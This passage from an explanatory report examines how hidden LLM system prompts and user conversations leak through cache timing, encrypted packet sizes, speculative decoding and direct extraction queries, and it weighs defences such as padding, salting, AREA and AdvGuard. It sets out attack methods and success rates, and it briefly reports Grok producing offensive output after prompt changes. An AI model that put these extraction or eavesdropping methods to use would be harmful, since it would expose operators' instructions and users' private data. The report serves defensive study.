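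For most secret prompts, though, a gateway could separate operators and keep most of the benefit of caching. Only the furniture shop should be sending its own instructions, so a cache reserved for the shop would still serve nearly all the repeated requests. The shop would pay more only if it also separated its own customers, since each would then need a stored copy of the same prompt. A salt for each account closes the channel between accounts but not within them, so Sun and Xiao recommend that providers accept an isolation key from whichever layer can tell the customers apart. The gateway would supply keys for operators, and the shop would supply keys for the people who use its assistant.

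## Traffic captures of encrypted model responses

A network eavesdropper sends no requests and only records encrypted packets, so separating caches does not prevent this attack. Packet sizes reveal information about the response because encryption hides the words but hardly changes the length of the text.

*Whisper Leak* gives the relation between what goes into the encryption and what comes out as

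size of encrypted data = size of original data + C

where C is a small constant. This isn't a flaw in TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, which was never meant to hide sizes. If a service sent each reply whole, an observer would learn only its total length. Streaming replaces that one number with a long list of them. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2025), Geoff McDonald, who co-wrote *Whisper Leak*, explains that tokens usually have between one and seven characters, about four and a half on average in English, and that these attacks work because the lengths vary.

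Suppose the furniture shop's assistant sends one token per packet and C is 100 bytes. A reply that begins "Yes, you can" produces packets of 103, 101, 104 and 104 bytes, counting the space before a word as part of its token. One that begins "No, we will" produces packets of 102, 101, 103 and 105 bytes. An observer can tell these two openings apart by packet size, but can't distinguish "Yes, you can" from "Yes, but not" because both produce the same four sizes.

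In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University dealt with such ambiguities by training a language model to turn lists of token lengths into plausible sentences. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), the attack reconstructed 27% of replies and inferred the topic of 53%.

### Recognising one topic

McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise a topic without reconstructing any text. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They put each version to 28 commercial models 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the sizes and arrival times of the packets. They then trained three kinds of classifier, one based on decision trees and two on neural networks, and tested them on 20 versions of the question excluded from the training data.

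The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of the conversations a classifier flags are real targets as it catches more of them. A perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored at least 97% on 17 of the 28 models. In the paper's text, these 17 are described as above 98%, but its results show only 13 at 98% or more. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Sizes usually revealed more than timing. On Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100% from sizes alone, while none scored above 65% from timing alone.

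These tests contained nearly as many target questions as unrelated ones. Few people ask about money laundering in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target. They projected that every alarm would be correct for 17 models if the classifier caught only a fifth of the targets, and for eight models even if it caught half.

The test was too small to support that projection. The published percentages fit a test set of about 2,340 unrelated questions. In a set that size, a single false alarm lowers the projected precision from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier catches half the targets. Even with no false alarms in 2,340 questions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.13% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 13 false alarms in 10,000 conversations, or about 26 for every target caught. Microsoft also cautions in its public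 account of *Whisper Leak* that the volume and diversity of the data limit these estimates.

An eavesdropper could do better with more data. When McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 recordings from one model, all three classifiers improved. However, every target was a version of one question, so the experiment shows that an eavesdropper can recognise a known question in different wordings. It didn't test recognition of a broad subject such as financial crime.

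### Reconstructing conversations

In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover both the user's prompt and the reply. They sorted applications into seven types by how they send text, and found usable leaks in six. The observer in their study uses the number of tokens that arrive together and the number of characters in each token or group. The table shows how often a classifier picked the right topic out of ten, where guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

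| Service | Medical conversations (%) | Legal conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | 98.2 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek's interface for programmers | 93.7 | 88.7 |
| OpenAI's interface for programmers (GPT-4o) | 73.0 | 80.7 |
| A separate chatbot built on a GPT model | 92.0 | 89.2 |

The last two rows matter to operators because their servers can expose token lengths that the provider had hidden. OpenAI's interface usually put two tokens in each packet, which hid their individual lengths. The separate chatbot received these pairs and sent the tokens to its user one at a time, exposing their lengths. An operator's server also removes any padding the provider added when it decrypts the response, then sends the text on in new packets.

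An attacker using NetEcho to recover a whole conversation first holds thousands of conversations with the same application and records their traffic. NetEcho finds the ones whose traffic most resembles the victim's. One language model then writes a reply that fits the observed lengths, and another guesses the question. NetEcho sends its guesses to the application and keeps those whose traffic best matches the victim's. Attacking 1,200 conversations cost about $55 in fees and took about 150 hours of GPU time. Zhang, Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%.

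That rate is less impressive than it looks, because a recovery counted as successful if its average similarity to the original was at least 50%. The medical prompts all followed one questionnaire format. The conversations that NetEcho retrieved in its first step already had an embedding similarity of 0.94 to the victim's prompts, and the later steps raised this to at most 0.96.

The evidence is stronger for the wording of replies. The reconstructed text's similarity to the GPT-based chatbot's medical replies, measured character by character on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.32 after the first step to 0.85 at the end. On DeepSeek's interface, which groups tokens, similarity reached only 0.38 for medical replies but 0.71 for legal ones. An eavesdropper can therefore recover much of a reply's wording in some applications, if they can use the same application and know what kind of questions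 people ask it.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, in which a large model checks tokens drafted by a faster model, adds a second pattern to the traffic. If the large model accepts three drafted tokens, they leave the server together in a large packet, whereas a rejected draft results in a small packet with a single token. The sequence of large and small packets shows which parts of the reply were easy to predict.

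Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used this sequence to work out which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. They recorded up to 30 replies to each question, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on new recordings. The table shows its accuracy at two settings for how randomly the model picks its words. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

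| Scheme and source of the draft | Less random (%) | More random (%) |
|---|---|---|
| REST, text retrieved from a datastore | 100 | 99.6 |
| BiLD, a smaller model | 95.2 | 63.6 |
| LADE, word sequences the model produced earlier | 91.6 | 61.2 |
| EAGLE, the large model's internal features | 77.6 | 24.0 |

These figures depend on the attacker having recorded the exact questions beforehand. When users reworded the questions, accuracy fell to at most 40% for REST and about 20% for BiLD and LADE.

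The EAGLE test ran on a rented server more than 1,500 miles from the user. 77.6% of the questions could be identified from packet sizes, compared with 14.4% from the gaps between packets. Heavy load obscures these gaps, as it does cache timing, but it doesn't change how many tokens the model accepts. Timing can still reveal information about conversations. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reprints the abstract of a 2024 study in which Carlini and Nasr inferred conversation topics with over 90% precision on open-source systems, where an attacker who actively interfered could also recover phone or credit card numbers from messages. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish specific messages or infer the user's language.

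Wei and colleagues also showed that REST can leak an operator's data. REST drafts tokens by looking up similar text in a datastore, which an operator might fill with internal documents or past conversations. The attacker is an ordinary user who can see which tokens arrive together. Any group of tokens that the model accepted from a draft must be in the datastore. In a test that used a public collection of 120,000 conversations as the datastore, the attack identified about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours.

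This number is a poor measure of how much confidential information would leak. The user sees only drafted text that the large model accepted, so the attack confirms that words in a reply also occur in the datastore. Many such sequences are probably stock phrases. A customer's address in the datastore would stay hidden unless the model wrote it in a reply. To remove the risk, Wei and colleagues recommend using only public data for drafting and anonymising any personal details.

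### Identifying models and agents

Operators may also want to hide which model they rent and which tools it uses. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sent each of 60 prompts to ten models 100 times, producing 60,000 traffic recordings. At best, they identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. With 20 candidate models, accuracy was still 92.2%. The classifier could also distinguish two models built from the same base, one of which had extra training in scientific reasoning.

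The researchers tested open-weight models of roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters that they had downloaded, although the paper's title refers to cloud services. The results don't show how well an eavesdropper could distinguish the much larger commercial models, whose providers also group and pad tokens in different ways.

The benchmark also tested whether traffic reveals what a user is doing. A classifier using only the reply traffic sorted unseen prompts into six categories, such as summarising or writing code, with 67.4% accuracy, although the abstract gives 76.7%. For teams of AI agents, which divide a task and call a model repeatedly, it identified which of ten kinds of task the team was doing with about 86% accuracy. With traffic from only one agent, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised.

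Agents that use tools leave more distinctive traffic than plain chatbots, because a web search, a wait for an outside service and an image download each have different timing. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) identified with 94.1% accuracy which of five kinds of activity an agent was performing, and with 86.7% accuracy which of 50 agents a person was using. They chose requests that would trigger each agent's main function, so an eavesdropper would probably be less accurate with casual use.

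They then tested whether the agents people use reveal their occupation. For simulated users in the 551 occupations where language models are most useful, the correct occupational group, out of 12, was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time. The rate was 58.9% across all 923 occupations and 69.1% for 49 real participants, based on which agents they preferred to use. Three random guesses would include the correct group 25% of the time if the groups were equally common.

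### How much reaches an operator's prompt

These studies inferred topics, known questions, the text of conversations, models, agents, tasks and occupations, but none tried to recover a system prompt. Only the datastore attack targeted an operator's confidential text.

A system prompt affects the traffic because it changes the reply. In one test, Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions before and after each user's prompt, much as an operator's software does. A classifier trained without these instructions then identified the model 69.5% of the time, down from 93.2%. The instructions evidently changed the traffic a good deal, but the test doesn't show that an observer could work out their content.

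A rival who wants the furniture shop's prompt has little reason to eavesdrop. At best, a traffic attack recovers the text of the assistant's replies, which the rival can already get by opening the shop's chat window. Eavesdropping would be more useful against a product that outsiders can't use, such as a law firm's internal assistant. But the attacks in these studies mostly rely on training data recorded from the same application, so an outsider would have to find a substitute for that data.

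The shop's server also sends the system prompt to the provider with every question. This request doesn't cross the customer's wireless network, but an eavesdropper on the connection between the server and the provider could estimate the combined length of the prompt and the question from the size of the encrypted request. The length reveals almost nothing about the prompt's wording, though a sudden change might indicate that the shop had edited its instructions.

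For operators, the greater risk is to customer data. If the assistant repeats a delivery address to a customer, its token lengths leak with the rest of the reply. Many addresses share the same token lengths, so the lengths alone would seldom identify one, but they could help an eavesdropper choose among a few candidates.

### Padding, batching and injected packets

A service can disguise its packets by adding meaningless characters to each one, sending tokens in batches, or injecting dummy packets. The table shows the measured effects. The scores from *Whisper Leak* are areas under the precision-recall curve, and the scores from Wei and colleagues are the share of 50 questions identified.

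| Defence | Test | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | *Whisper Leak*, GPT-4o mini on Azure | 97.5 | 92.9 | Slightly more data |
| Batches of five tokens | *Whisper Leak*, GPT-4o mini | 98.2 | 94.8 | Text appears in bursts |
| Injected packets | *Whisper Leak*, GPT-4o mini | 98.1 | 93.3 | Two to three times the traffic |
| Random padding, up to 48 bytes | Wei and colleagues, REST | 100 | 27 | Five to eight times the text data |
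| Batches from 20 decoding steps | Wei and colleagues, REST | 100 | 52 | Longer waits between pieces |
| Padding to a fixed 1,024 bytes | Wei and colleagues, all schemes tested | up to 100 | 2 | 230 times the text data |

The small drops in the first three rows matter more than they appear to. For undefended models that scored between 91% and 94%, the classifier's projected precision was only about 2% when it caught a tenth of the rare targets. This supports Microsoft's judgement that its padding on Azure leaves no practical risk from current attacks. GPT-4o mini was also unusually hard to protect, since batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for the other models tested.

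Only fixed padding reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, as the general difference between padding and random noise would suggest. Total traffic would grow by much less than 230-fold, because that figure counts only the text of the tokens. Each packet also carries fixed formatting data, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues put at about 264 bytes per group of tokens on DeepSeek's interface. With that data included, a packet with one average token would grow about fivefold, and a reply of 200 such packets would total roughly 260 kilobytes, less than many photographs.

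Several providers have adopted random padding. Cloudflare introduced it in March 2024 after the Ben-Gurion researchers contacted the company, according to its *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*. McDonald and Bar Or notified providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or never answered. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already sent tokens in batches, probably for reasons unrelated to security. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that the consumer chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini used both batching and padding, in packets of several thousand bytes. Of the seven arrangements, they considered only this one fully defended.

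According to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a reference page for programmers, padding is on by default, and developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI. That setting covers only the connection between the furniture shop's server and OpenAI. An eavesdropper in a café sees the connection between the shop's server and the customer, which the shop has to protect itself. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that popular software for building chat windows has no option for padding, so the shop would have to add it or send each reply in one piece.

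## Surveys of deployed applications and their hidden prompts

An observer has little reason to time replies or record packets if an application reveals its system prompt when asked. The added risk from side channels therefore depends on how often asking directly works.

In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested for prompt leakage on six platforms where developers publish applications: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and platforms run by Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They picked 200 applications from each platform, varying in popularity, function and category, and sent each application a set of known extraction queries, repeating each query ten times. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (88.7%) disclosed their prompts. The rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across platforms.

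The researchers had no copies of the true prompts to compare with, so they accepted a disclosure if the developer confirmed it, or if the application gave text with the same meaning in at least seven of ten tries and two researchers agreed after reading the logs. Repetition exposes a model that invents a new answer each time, but not one that keeps inventing the same plausible prompt from the application's name and description, so the true disclosure rate may be somewhat lower.

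Earlier surveys of custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files, found similar rates. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) reports that most of them exposed their system prompts almost completely. Serpa and colleagues cite a rate of 92.2% across 14,904 custom GPTs from *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025). The methods differ too much to establish a trend, but there is no sign that three years of publicity solved the problem.

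About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction not to disclose the prompt. Nobody knows how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had this instruction, because their prompts stayed hidden. Even if all 136 did, about 550 of the 690 applications with the instruction would still have leaked. At best, the instruction lowered the leak rate from 100% to 80%.

Every leaked prompt contained the application's task logic, but more sensitive material was rare. By the percentages in the first section, about 31 applications exposed a developer's personal data, 17 exposed credentials, and eight or nine exposed internal defence rules, mostly on one platform.

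The survey covered applications built on public platforms. It doesn't show how often prompts leak from products that companies run on their own servers, where a company like the furniture shop can check replies before customers see them. Such products can still leak. Serpa and colleagues point to public collections of prompts that strangers extracted from more than 30 commercial AI products, including the coding assistants Cursor and Devin.

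All six platforms acknowledged the reports from Yang and colleagues. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, and the other four assigned no severity. OpenAI's bug bounty policy excludes this kind of problem, on the grounds that model safety issues are not separate bugs that can be fixed directly. The researchers also contacted 368 developers, many of whom were surprised that users could obtain their prompts. Some deleted personal information or revoked exposed keys. Revoking a key makes the leaked copy useless, but developers have no comparable remedy for leaked instructions.

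### A count of models that failed once

Serpa and colleagues tested models instead of finished applications. Their audit, Nevan, covered the 363 models in OpenRouter's catalogue on 6 October 2026 that accepted and produced text. Each model received the same system prompt, with a random code and an instruction to protect it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to obtain the code. It succeeded at least once with 296 models and failed with 50. The other 17 were unavailable or unsuitable for the test.

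This does not mean that a conversation has an 82% chance of disclosing a secret. Once the agent had obtained the code from a model, it moved on to the others. A model that fails in every conversation therefore counts the same as one that fails in one conversation out of a hundred. If a model discloses its secret in a share p of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the probability of at least one disclosure in n conversations is

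1 − (1 − p)^n

If each conversation has a 1% chance of producing a disclosure, the chance of at least one is 10% over ten conversations and 99% over 500. A tester who runs more conversations with each model would therefore count more failures among the same models.

The same reasoning applies to the models that disclosed nothing. Late in the campaign, the agent held about 2,700 conversations with 68 models, an average of 40 per model, and obtained only one new code. A model that discloses nothing in 40 independent conversations could still have a true failure rate as high as 7% (at 95% confidence).

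The models that resisted extraction were nevertheless far from random. Half were OpenAI's, including every GPT-6 model in the catalogue. Many of these OpenAI models were variants of one another. Five others were Anthropic's, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 resisted extraction, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 did not.

The test is a better measure of how well models protect credentials than of how well they protect business rules, because it counted only exact copies of the code as leaks. A model that freely paraphrased its instructions would have passed, although a paraphrase is enough to reveal the furniture shop's discount ceiling. The code also had no stated purpose, and Serpa and colleagues caution that a model might protect a bank card number differently.

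For most of the applications and models in these surveys, asking for the prompt is easier than any of the side-channel attacks described so far. Side channels matter more on the models where asking failed, since an attacker has to infer the text.

### Why instructions fail, and a defence

To find out why instructions not to disclose the prompt fail so often, Yang and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. They measured the ratio

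DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

where A_def is the average attention that the reply gives to the tokens of the protective instruction, and A_adv is the average attention it gives to the attacker's message. In three models with seven or eight billion parameters, successful extractions tended to have lower ratios than failed ones, starting with the first token of the reply.

The imbalance arises when the model scores each earlier token for relevance to what it is about to write. The attacker's tokens score slightly higher, and softmax magnifies the difference, so a token whose score is higher by 1 gets 2.7 times the attention. Yang and colleagues call this shift "attention drift". The ratio may partly be a result of compliance, since a model that is going to comply with a request would presumably attend to it more anyway.

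Their defence, AREA, tries to restore the balance. It places a soft prompt directly after the protective instruction. A soft prompt is a short series of trained number lists that take the place of tokens but need not correspond to any words. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the soft prompt, to minimise

λ_t L_t + λ_b L_b + λ_u L_u

L_t falls as the first token of the reply attends more to the instruction and less to the user's message. L_b falls as the model becomes more likely to answer extraction attempts with a fixed refusal, and L_u falls as its replies to ordinary questions come closer to those of the undefended application. The three λ values set the balance between these goals. Training used 200 ordinary questions and 20 extraction attempts, and took about nine minutes per system prompt on one high-end GPU.

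The table compares defences on Llama 3.1 8B. A language model assigned the scores in both columns, on a scale from 1 to 10. SysVec, a 2025 method, replaces the text of the system prompt with numbers inside the model.

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Quality of ordinary replies (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Protective instruction only | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 |
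| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

PromptKeeper did much worse in these tests than in those by Jiang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor quality of its ordinary replies to the open-ended prompts they used. Harmless replies to such prompts vary widely in probability, so PromptKeeper's check often misclassifies them as leaks and replaces them.

AREA protects prompts less well against a determined attacker. In a deliberately pessimistic test, an automated attacker compared its results with the true prompt, which a real attacker could not know, and kept the closest attempts. After 90 rounds, the embedding similarity between the replies and the prompt had risen to about 0.67, mostly because the replies paraphrased or summarized the prompt. Yang and colleagues recovered some of the protection by accepting less useful replies, and they describe AREA as a mitigation without guarantees.

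Training the soft prompt also requires the model's weights, so a shop that rents a closed model would need the provider to train one for each system prompt. The scores measure only the text of replies, so they don't show whether AREA's refusals form a pattern that leaks information, as refusals did in two models in a small test by Serpa and colleagues.

### Detecting extraction attempts

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a program that uses the similarity between a user's messages to detect attempts to extract the system prompt. Someone who keeps refining an extraction attempt sends many similar messages, while a customer who asks about sofas, then delivery, then returns sends messages with little in common.

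AdvGuard first checks each message separately with a trained classifier. It then links the message to the most similar earlier one in the same session, if their embeddings are close enough, and adds up the similarities within each group of linked messages. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high totals. A small neural network then examines the pattern of links to distinguish attacks from innocent repetition, such as a customer revising a letter of complaint. If it finds an attack, AdvGuard refuses all further messages in the session.

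In streams where one message in ten was an attack, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of ordinary messages. Nayan and colleagues also ran two attacks that adapt to the replies they receive, using four small open-weight models. The attacks recovered 73% to 95% of system prompts exactly without a defence, and at most 1% with AdvGuard. PromptKeeper did about as well in this test, but it needs the system prompt and the model's probabilities, while AdvGuard uses only the users' messages. AdvGuard adds an average of 33 ms per message.

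Attacks are probably much rarer in real traffic. If a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 3.4% of ordinary messages, the earlier formula gives the share of flagged messages that are attacks. That share is about 76% when one message in ten is an attack, but less than 3% when one in a thousand is. A shop that receives ten thousand questions a day would wrongly refuse about 340 of them. That is the worst case, since several of the test streams produced no false alarms.

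AdvGuard also needs at least 30 linked messages before it analyses their pattern. Until then it relies on the classifier, which caught at least 95% of attack messages in one group of tests but only 69% in another. About nine in ten of the successful conversations in Nevan contained a single message from the attacker, so AdvGuard would have to rely mostly on the classifier to catch attacks of that kind.

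Nayan and colleagues exclude side channels and attackers who spread their queries over several accounts. Their program would presumably also miss someone who reconstructs a prompt from replies to varied, ordinary questions, as output2prompt does.

### Designing for disclosure

The earlier advice to treat a system prompt as neither a secret nor a security control comes from OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. It argues that the real danger lies in storing passwords in the prompt or letting the model decide what each user may do, rather than in disclosure itself.

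In one of its examples, a bank's system prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day. OWASP warns that a customer who learns the limit could get around it, but that would be possible only if the model alone enforced it. If the bank's payment software rejects transactions over the limit, reading the prompt doesn't help the customer. The same is true of the furniture shop's discount ceiling.

OWASP recommends keeping credentials and permission structures in systems the model can't reach directly, and checking replies with a separate program. It suggests using separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access, and giving each agent only the access it needs. Serpa and colleagues reach similar conclusions from their results. They add that a language model should not be the sole judge in a consequential decision, such as screening job candidates, because the material under review may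 contain instructions that manipulate the model.

OWASP also observes that users can work out many of a prompt's restrictions by using the application, which agrees with the experiments on ordinary replies. OWASP's advice protects the bank's money and the shop's database, but it does little for an operator whose main asset is the wording of the prompt, since the model has to receive that wording to follow it.

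### Prompts that companies publish

Some companies publish their assistants' system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the non-profit's ratings of AI companies, listed Anthropic and xAI as publishing theirs in November 2025, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as not doing so. Z.ai releases its model weights, so anyone who hosts the model can write their own prompt, but the institute found that the company does not disclose the prompt it uses on its own service.

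It is less clear whether xAI published its prompts in 2026. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, published in April, the programmer Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) praised Anthropic's published prompts.

Anthropic began publishing its system prompts in August 2024. According to ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*, the company said this would help developers and the public understand how the models work in practice. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after two unauthorised changes, one of which led to political censorship and the other to racially charged statements. In July 2025, Willison quoted the company's explanation that users should be able to see "what it is we're asking Grok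 to do".

For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, according to its *System prompts* page. It does not publish the versions for other chats. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the prompts for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and its workplace assistant, Claude Cowork, are also missing.

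Willison noticed that the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, but the model could still describe rules for using it. When he asked where the rules came from, the model replied that the core prompt is followed by more blocks of instructions, which vary with the features turned on. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that it publishes only the core prompt.

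### Secrecy and openness

The main commercial argument for keeping prompts secret is that it prevents copying. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* warns that someone who extracts a custom GPT's prompt and files can replicate it and claim to own the copy. The furniture shop's rival could likewise extract the shop's tuned nine-hundred-word prompt and use it the same afternoon. It is uncertain how much this would help the rival. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that similarity scores don't measure what a stolen prompt is worth to someone who copies it, and the shop's product also depends on its catalogue, order data and tools.

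Secrecy can also make rules harder to evade. OWASP describes an attacker who reads a prompt's list of prohibitions and then writes a message to bypass them. Everyday rules show in the replies anyway, so hiding the list mainly protects rarely triggered ones, such as a shop's rule for flagging suspicious returns. The shop could move such a rule into ordinary software and keep it secret there.

One argument for openness is that system prompts influence what people read, and users can't object to an instruction they don't know about. In July 2025, Grok answered a question about its surname by repeating a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler", and it searched for Elon Musk's views when users asked for its opinions. xAI changed the prompt and published the changes, so Willison (2025) could point readers to the new line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis.

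Published prompts also let outsiders follow changes that a company doesn't announce. When Willison compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, he found a long new section against reproducing song lyrics. He suspected it was connected to a lawsuit by music publishers that had become public days earlier. According to an AI-generated summary he posted, the new version also dropped explicit rules against encouraging users to keep talking. People concerned about emotional dependence on chatbots would want to know about that change.

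This scrutiny works only if the published prompt matches the one in use. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 partly on a sentence in its system prompt, but Willison found that the sentence had never appeared in the company's published prompt history. He recommended publishing each new prompt automatically. The statistical tests for confirming a known prompt could help outsiders check whether a published prompt is accurate. However, if a company leaves some blocks unpublished, as Anthropic does, even an accurate core prompt would appear to differ from the one in use.

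The two sides are often arguing about different parts of a prompt, because copying depends mostly on the exact wording, while accountability depends on what the instructions tell the model to do. The furniture shop could announce that its assistant recommends the shop's own brands first without revealing the prompt's wording. A company can also disclose its prompt to a regulator and keep it from rivals. For example, companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in the report they submit to the EU's AI Office on each model.

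## Tests and proofs of cache defences

A company that shows its prompt to a regulator but not to its rivals needs a server whose shared cache does not let those rivals confirm the text. Researchers have tried separating tenants, letting them share only text that seems harmless, and letting them share all text but delaying some replies.

### Separate lookup keys

vLLM cuts each prompt into blocks and stores the keys and values for each block under a lookup key. The first lookup key is a hash of the first block's tokens. Each later one is a hash of the block's tokens together with the previous lookup key. A cache salt goes into the first hash, and because every later key builds on the first, a single salt changes all of them. Two tenants with different salts therefore cannot reuse each other's blocks, even when they send identical text. According to Pennas and colleagues, vLLM introduced this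 option after the disclosure of a security vulnerability in its shared cache in 2025.

A salt protects the furniture shop only if nobody else can send requests under it. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes KVGov, a system in which the server computes the salt from the customer's authenticated identity and a secret only the server knows, so a rival cannot get the shop's salt by putting the shop's name in a request. The calculation adds about 1.3 microseconds, while the first token took 33 to 150 ms to arrive on the paper's main test server.

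KVGov's main result comes from a simulation in which three known attacks always succeeded without the defence and never with it. This adds little evidence that the defence works, because the simulation gave each tenant a separate cache and then confirmed that tenants could not hit each other's entries. KVGov acknowledges that its security claim rests on the hash function instead. That argument is sound, and Sun and Xiao likewise conclude that, in their model, giving each account its own salt prevents leakage between accounts.

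Separate salts also stop tenants from sharing cached copies of harmless text. To avoid this, *Governing the KV Cache* suggests leaving the shared opening of a prompt unsalted and adding the salt at the block where customers' prompts begin to differ. With 2,000 shared tokens followed by 119 private ones, the server would process 8 blocks instead of 133. The first token would arrive after an estimated 41 ms, compared with 150 ms without a cache and 33 ms with everything cached, so tenants would keep 93% of the time saved by full caching. With 1,500 shared tokens, they would keep 63%. These figures are extrapolated from timings of a seven-billion-parameter model on an A100, because current engines do not accept a salt partway through a prompt.

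This compromise, like a gateway that shares only a public opening, is unsuitable for a secret system prompt because the consultancy could still test its template.

An operator whose provider offers no salt can get a similar effect by putting a long random code at the very top of its prompt. A cache match has to start at the first token, so anyone without the code would be unable to match the text below it. The operator's own requests would all carry the same code, so they could still share cached work. On a server that matches single tokens, though, an observer could try to recover the code one token at a time.

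### Sharing only what seems safe

*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeKV, a system that aims to separate tenants only where their text is sensitive. SafeKV marks every new cache block as private, then checks it in the background. Fixed rules catch email addresses, phone numbers and other text with a standard format. A small language model checks for less obvious personal information, and a large one checks the whole conversation when the small model's result is uncertain. Blocks that pass become available to all tenants. A monitor makes a block private again if the pattern of requests for it looks like probing.

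Chu and colleagues report that SafeKV achieves up to 2.66 times the throughput of full separation. Abu Bakar puts its average success rate against attacks above 94%. The code is not public, so Pennas and colleagues rebuilt the system on vLLM from its description. Their version protected about 97% of prompts that contained secrets, but missed details without a recognisable format, such as "I work in the only bakery in the city". The small model that checked prompts took around two seconds per check, and other tenants could not reuse a block until the check had finished. When this model ran on the same graphics processor as the main model, it also left less memory for the cache.

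Several of the researchers who built PromptPeek later developed a finer-grained version of this idea, *CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In the prompts they examined, which combined search questions with retrieved passages, users had written only 8.8% of the text, and a standard detector flagged 0.2% of the text as personal data. A system that shares whole blocks must withhold an entire block if it contains one flagged token. CachePrune removes only the flagged tokens and stores the stretches between them, which later prompts can reuse wherever the same words appear. A token's keys and values depend on the text before it, so CachePrune recomputes the tokens that draw heavily on text outside their stretch.

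A CachePrune prototype on vLLM produced the first token up to 4.5 times faster than systems without cache sharing between users. The shared text can still hint at the details removed from it. An attack that tried to infer them recovered 2.2% exactly and the meaning of 6.4%. Like SafeKV, CachePrune directly leaks any details its detector misses.

These systems protect users' personal data, not operators' instructions. CachePrune counts system instructions among the harmless text that tenants can share. An operator could add its project codes or keys to SafeKV's rules. But a discount policy contains no personal data, so the detector would probably release the furniture shop's prompt to all tenants.

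CacheSolidarity, a defence by Pennas and colleagues, tracks who reuses a text rather than its content. Each block records the user who first stored it. Suppose many customers send the same form followed by their own names. When a second customer's request matches the form, the server allows the reuse but flags the last block that the two requests share. A third customer can still reuse the form, but not a name that somebody else has stored after it.

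In tests on vLLM with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, CacheSolidarity achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than full separation. It protected about 96% of prompts that contained secrets. In the rest, the secret was in the first block or the attacker guessed it on the first try, before the server had flagged anything. On average, 3.24% of secrets were guessed on the first try. Someone searching for an unknown name will rarely guess it on the first try, but the consultancy needs only one guess because it already has the template.

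Pennas and colleagues also prove a conditional form of noninterference. If two cache states differ only in the content of other users' entries, an attacker's request produces the same pattern of hits and misses in both, provided that it hits neither the first block nor any unflagged block in either state. As written, the guarantee is very weak. Reuse has to begin at the first block, so a request that misses there misses everywhere, and the theorem covers only requests that get no hits at all. The accompanying explanation suggests that the exception should apply only to secrets in the first block, but the theorem does not establish that stronger claim.

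CacheSolidarity can also save work by switching off its protection when cache hits and misses take about equally long, as often happens on a busy server. This is safe only if the reply to the test request is the only thing an observer can time.

### Making a hit look like a miss

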